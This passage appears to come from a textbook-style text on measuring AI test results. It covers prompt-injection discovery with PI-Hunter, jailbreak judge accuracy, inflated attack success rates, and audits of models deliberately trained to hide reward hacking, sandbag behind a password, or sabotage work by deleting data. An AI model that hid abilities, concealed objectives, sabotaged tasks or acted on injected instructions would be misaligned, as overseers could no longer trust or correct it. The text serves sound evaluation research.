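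IMDA recommends component tests even when the application's answers are correct, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, the search system may retrieve irrelevant documents while the model happens to know the answer. A test of the whole application would pass, but the model might be unable to answer the next question without the right document. Testers who remove a component should compare the results prompt by prompt, since a filter could prevent ten failures while another component causes ten new ones, leaving the overall failure rate unchanged.

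A model's developer often has no finished application to test, because thousands of companies may later build different products with the model. Isolated tests can still help these companies shortlist models. In the study by An and colleagues, the eleven models ranked similarly for safety with and without documents (a rank correlation of about 0.83), even though the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B rose about thirtyfold when documents were added. A company would still need to test its own product to estimate how often users will see a failure.

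### Coverage of tools, sources and paths

Testers can measure coverage of a whole system by listing the sources it reads, the actions it can take and the paths between them. Suppose the library's assistant reads users' messages, catalogue entries and readers' reviews, and can show a loan record, renew a loan or send an email. That makes nine paths from a source to an action. Three tests could check whether a user's message leads to the right loan record, a catalogue entry leads to the right renewal, and a review leads to the right email. They would cover every source and every action but only three of the nine paths. None would show whether an instruction hidden in a review could make the assistant display someone else's loans.

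To count paths, testers need a log of what the system reads and does. Ma and colleagues warn that testers often cannot observe how an application assembles its prompts or what state its tools are in. They recommend giving each request an identifier that follows it through every component, so testers can trace a failure and replay the conversation that led to it.

Feng and colleagues define coverage by the values that users can ask a tool to use. Their program, INTENTEST, lists the tool's settings and sorts each setting's possible values into classes, which are valid, invalid, or missing information that the tool needs. For example, a smart lock's tool for admitting guests has settings for the guest's name, the start and end times, and whether access is permanent. A simplified list for this tool has 14 classes.

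The program writes one ordinary request for each class, then rewords it in ways that should keep the meaning but are likely to confuse the agent. The type of class determines the correct response. The agent should carry out a valid request, reject or question an invalid one, and ask for any missing information. In one test, a user wanted a guest to have access every week, which the lock did not support. The agent, running on GPT-4o mini, gave the guest permanent access instead.

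INTENTEST covers every class on its list from the start, so testers cannot use the score to decide when to stop. The list also treats each setting separately, so a suite could cover every class without testing contradictory combinations, such as a request for permanent access that includes an end time. Testers could use pairwise coverage to fill such gaps.

He, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *PI-Hunter*, use an agent's input sources as the items to cover. Their program looks for prompt injections already hidden in the material that the agent reads. Unlike most attack generators, it sends requests that look like ordinary use, in these steps:

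1. List the agent's tools and the sources they can read, such as emails and web pages.
2. Write a separate request for each suspicious source, such as asking the agent to summarise unread emails.
3. Run the requests, and have a model check what the agent read and did for signs of an injection.
4. Rewrite the requests to reach more material, for example by asking for older emails.
5. Temporarily block any injection that the program finds, so that the search moves on to others.

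The researchers planted injections in two benchmarks and measured source recall, the share of compromised sources found. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the strongest attack on AgentDojo, PI-Hunter's source recall was 0.83, compared with 0.26 for an agent that looked for injections without a set procedure. PI-Hunter's discoveries were also spread more evenly across sources. It averaged 0.84 on an entropy-based diversity score on AgentDojo, compared with 0.11 for the other agent.

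These figures reflect the whole procedure, not just the decision to cover each source. Another experiment better isolates the effect of that decision, because it changed only how PI-Hunter wrote its first requests. Precision is the share of reported sources that were actually compromised.

| First requests | Source recall | Source precision |
|---|---|---|
| General requests about the agent's subject | 0.19 | 0.23 |
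| Requests based on all sources together | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| A separate request for each source | 0.48 | 0.78 |

Writing a separate request for each source more than doubled recall compared with general requests, which is good evidence that a list of sources helps testers find injections. Even the best version missed more than half of the compromised sources in this experiment. Reaching a source once is not enough if the injection is in an older email, or if the agent acts on it only during a particular task.

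PI-Hunter found fewer injections when defences were in place, but it still found some. With PIGuard, a filter for prompt injections, its source recall against the strongest attack on AgentDojo fell from 0.48 to 0.30. This drop is partly a success for the filter, which blocks some injections before they can affect the agent.

He and colleagues have not tested PI-Hunter on live systems. There, a tester would not know how many sources contain injections and so could not calculate recall. The tester could still calculate the share of the agent's sources that the requests had reached, and use the log to find the sources that no test had reached.

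## How many of the failures found are real defects

Precision and recall, which He and colleagues used to assess PI-Hunter, also apply to tests in general. Precision is the share of reported failures that are genuine, and recall is the share of existing defects that the test found. Suppose a test reports 100 failures, a careful reader confirms 80 of them, and those 80 come from 12 of the model's 40 defects. Precision is 80% and recall is 30%. The tester can calculate precision by checking the reports, but can't calculate recall from them without knowing that the model has 40 defects.

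### How often judges are wrong

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two collections of answers to harmful requests. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores how fully the answer deals with each one. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 answers in the first collection and 95.2% of the 330 in the second. It counted 5.8% of the unsuccessful attacks in the first collection as successes, and 3.9% in the second.

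JailbreakBench, which prompts a model for a single overall verdict, matched human judgments on 85.5% of the second collection. But only 73 of those 330 attacks had succeeded, so a judge that labelled every attack unsuccessful would have scored 77.9%. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench missed 18 of the real successes and labelled 85 attacks successful, of which 30 were false alarms, giving it a precision of about 65%.

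*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. People labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with it on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The answers came from four open models responding to harmful requests, sent either directly or with one of four kinds of attack. The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would have scored 50%. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better, and the paper gives it as both 57% and 53%.

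The two studies disagree less than they seem to. HarmBench, a classifier trained for this task, matched the human labels for 88.3% of Mu's first collection, but for as few as 45% of answers in one part of *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Much of the gap probably arises because *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only answers that one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. Its results therefore measure a judge's accuracy on hard cases rather than over a whole test. They also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

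Even a good judge can have low precision when few attacks succeed. On Mu's second collection, JADES detected about 92% of the successes and raised false alarms on 3.9% of the other answers. If only 100 of 10,000 answers were real successes, JADES would correctly flag 92 of them and wrongly flag 386 other answers at the same rates, for a precision of 19%. The precision might be higher in practice, because most of the 10,000 answers would be plain refusals.

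A judge is more likely to wrongly count an attack as successful when the attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a prompt. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards.

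Using several judges did not solve this, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. Collecting several flagged answers for each request, instead of stopping at the first, helped more. If 22% of flagged answers are genuine and the errors are independent, five flagged answers give a 71% chance that at least one is genuine.

### Expert review and repeated runs

A more reliable check is to have experts review each finding and to run the prompt again. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report results for both in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their program starts with prompts in six categories, such as deception and misuse of tools. A model rewrites them, and the program keeps versions that cause worse failures or differ from earlier ones. An automated detector scores the answers, and two experts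 confirm the main findings.

| Method | Vulnerabilities found | False positives | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 12 | 8% | 92% |
| Random prompts | 5 | 23% | 60% |
| Templates | 18 | 15% | 78% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier program | 23 | 12% | 83% |
| New program | 47 | 11% | 89% |

The new program found almost four times as many vulnerabilities as the human experts, but its reports were slightly less reliable. These figures are weak evidence, however. The first version of the paper calls the target, GPT-OSS-20B, a hypothetical model, although OpenAI released a model with that name in 2025. That version also gives 89% as the reproduction rate, while the abstract of a later version gives 89% as the detection accuracy. The false positive rate presumably describes the detector's reports before the experts reviewed them, but the paper does not make this clear.

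Experts can also confirm an answer without establishing what caused it. One prompt in the study described a hypothetical test in which nobody would see the reply, then asked for the model's actual thoughts about human oversight. The model replied that oversight was limiting. The study's first version called this deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, but the model may have been playing along with the scenario. The later version adds that a single transcript does not prove hidden intent.

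Repeating a prompt can also lead testers to discard real defects, because a defect may not cause a failure every time. If a prompt fails in 30% of runs, three repeats will all pass about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Testers should therefore report how many repeats failed, not just whether the failure recurred.

### Comparing attack success rates

Many studies count an attack as successful if any of several attempts at a goal works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 63% over 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 98% over 392. A study that allows 392 attempts will therefore report a far higher success rate than one that allows a single attempt, even if the attacks are equally good.

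*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison that gave one method more chances to succeed than the other. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival method, GCG. Their method generated 392 answers for each goal, eight at each of 49 settings, and a program picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG had only one answer per goal.

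Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any attack by sending 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. In an earlier study with about 50 attempts per request, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many jailbreaks were no better than asking repeatedly.

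Two models with the same single-attempt success rate can also differ greatly after many attempts. Suppose the rate is 1% on both, but on the first model every goal has a 1% chance per attempt, while on the second model 1% of goals always succeed and the rest never do. After 100 attempts per goal, 63% of goals will have succeeded at least once on the first model, compared with 1% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. At most temperatures, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20%, but higher temperatures gave more goals a small chance of success, so the rate over 49 attempts rose.

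The choice of requests also affects how many failures are real defects. Without any attack, between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests succeeded, depending on the model, partly because many were not really harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

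Even with the same goals and number of attempts, a judge can make equally safe models look different. If a is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge detects, and f its false positive rate, then on average

measured rate = s × a + f × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successes on one system, with a false positive rate of 16%, and 90% on the other, with a false positive rate of 30%. If people label a sample of answers from each system, a tester can estimate s and f and recover the true rate:

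a = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

For the second system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. For this reason, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, recommends checking judges separately for each model and each attack method.

Results are easier to compare when one tester runs the same scenarios on every model. Suppose a tester finds that four AI agents cheat in an average of 1%, 4%, 8% and 50% of runs across 25 scenarios. A moderately inaccurate judge could not explain the gap between 8% and 50%, but it could affect the smaller figures. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, a model that never cheated would also appear to cheat in 1% of runs.

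The average also hides differences between scenarios. If each scenario accounts for an equal share of runs, a rate of 4% could mean occasional cheating in all 25 scenarios or constant cheating in one. The rates do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary use unless the scenarios match what people ask agents to do.

### Planting defects to measure recall

Nobody can list all of a model's defects, because there are too many possible prompts to try and testers may disagree about whether two failures share a cause. Researchers can instead train a known defect into a model and test whether people or programs can find it without being told what it is. Software testers do something similar when they plant small errors in a program to produce mutants.

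Planted defects can help estimate the number of natural ones. If testers plant 20 defects and find 10 of them, along with 30 natural ones, the estimated number of natural defects is 30 × 20/10 = 60. This assumes that the two kinds are equally easy to find.

In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model the objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Reward hacking means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to encourage. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams of human auditors detected the objective.

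People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so researchers have also built automated auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. With so few behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

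*AuditBench*, described earlier, is much larger, and its overall success rates combine very different results for models trained in different ways. When models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training not to admit it, the investigator agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged over the tools. When they had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training not to admit it, the agent succeeded in 22.2%. On these harder models, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of conversation alone. Both groups included all 14 behaviours, so the detection rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted them.

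These success rates are generous because one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

A later tool trains an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a 59% success rate for this tool on *AuditBench*, compared with 53% for the next-best method. But the revised *AuditBench* paper reports 58.0% for its own best tool, so the real advantage may be very small.

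In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during tests. These two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. With 160 person-hours to examine the models, the auditors flagged all three sound models and only one of the two sandbaggers, for a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%. In a second phase, they could also train the models, which helped them find the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

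*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from another blind test. The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two sound models. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher given two hours to examine the results classified all five models correctly.

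Petri's summary and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Transcripts of the other two committing sabotage usually had high scores, but these barely raised the averages. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.08. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

It is uncertain how closely these planted defects resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal values. This may make the behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually in ordinary training. The saboteurs were also easier to catch because they had not been trained to hide what they did. The sandbagging models may have been harder to detect than natural cases because a team designed them to fool the auditors.

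Anthropic's 2025 agent also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Nobody knows how many other such behaviours it missed, so its result of seven out of ten applies only to planted ones.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose the library picks 3,000 questions at random from real use, runs each one once, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

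(1 − p)^3000.

If a model's failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests would be about 5%, so 3,000 clean tests put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1%. For n clean tests, the bound is roughly 3/n. A rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million queries, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests.

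The bound depends on how the tests were done:

- The questions must be independent. If they come from 30 conversations with 100 similar questions each, the library has learned much less than it would from 3,000 unrelated ones.
- The oracle must detect the failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 0.125%.
- The system and its use must stay the same. The bound may no longer hold after a model update or the arrival of a new group of users.

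The bound also does not protect against a deliberate attacker. A system that fails on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary questions may still have one prompt that makes it fail every time, and an attacker can keep sending that prompt.

A coverage score doesn't bound how often real prompts fail, because it only measures which items the tests reached. A suite can cover 100 categories with one passing prompt in each, even if the model fails on 10% of prompts in every category. Neuron coverage scores barely change in response to errors.

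An adaptive search cannot provide this bound on the failure rate either, because it chooses each prompt in response to earlier answers, so its 3,000 attempts are neither independent nor typical of real use. An unsuccessful search shows that a particular attacker found nothing within its budget. For rare defects that a skilled attacker could exploit, this result may be more useful than the results of 3,000 ordinary questions.

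Planted defects help to show how much an unsuccessful search means. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden behaviour. If the search finds such behaviours 58% of the time and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) = 9.5%.

If the search succeeds 22% of the time, as on the hardest *AuditBench* models, the chance falls only to about 16%. These figures hold only if the suspected behaviour is as easy to find as the planted ones.

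### Estimating failures nobody has seen

When a random sample does contain failures, testers can use the ones they found to estimate how much they missed. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, relies on the types of failure that occurred exactly once. If a sample contains n failures and n₁ types occurred once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is approximately

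n₁ / n.

Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen user prompts produce 200 failures of 30 types, and 12 of these types occur only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. About 12/10,000 of all prompts, or 0.12%, would produce a failure of a type the test missed, so a million queries would produce about 1,200 such failures. The test nearly missed the 12 types it found only once, and having so many of them suggests that other, similarly rare types remain unseen.

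The estimate does not show how many types remain, since the 1,200 failures could belong to three types or 300. It will also rise if testers sort failures more finely, because more types will then occur only once.

Like the bound for a clean result, the estimate requires a random sample, so it can mislead when the search is adaptive. In the earlier example, an attack campaign had 82 successes of one type and two of each of nine others. No type occurred exactly once, so the formula gives a zero chance of a new type. But the attacker may have repeated what worked, so the estimate is weak evidence of what other attackers might find.

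Good-Turing also can't help when a test finds no failures, because there are no types to count. Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead uses a limited set of tests to forecast whether a risk will appear after release. The method estimates the chance that each test prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour and extrapolates from the highest values. A program can calculate this chance, even when it is tiny, from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of a particular harmful answer.

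Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a failure chance above one in a million, ten have a chance above one in 100,000, and one has a chance above one in 10,000. Running each prompt once would almost certainly produce no failures. But prompts with a tenfold higher chance of failure are ten times rarer, and if this pattern continues, about one prompt in a million will have a failure chance above 10%. Ten million queries will include about ten such prompts.

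A similar forecast is possible for repeated attempts at the same goals. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that the success rate A(k) after k attempts approximately follows

−log A(k) ∝ k^(−b),

where b depends on how many goals have almost no chance of success per attempt. Suppose 80% of goals succeed within 100 attempts. With b = 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 89%. If every goal had the same chance per attempt, it would be almost 100%.

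Both forecasts can fail if the pattern changes outside the tested range. A defect that depends on a particular trigger, such as the password in the sandbagging models, might not show up in testing, because prompts without the trigger could have almost no chance of producing a failure.
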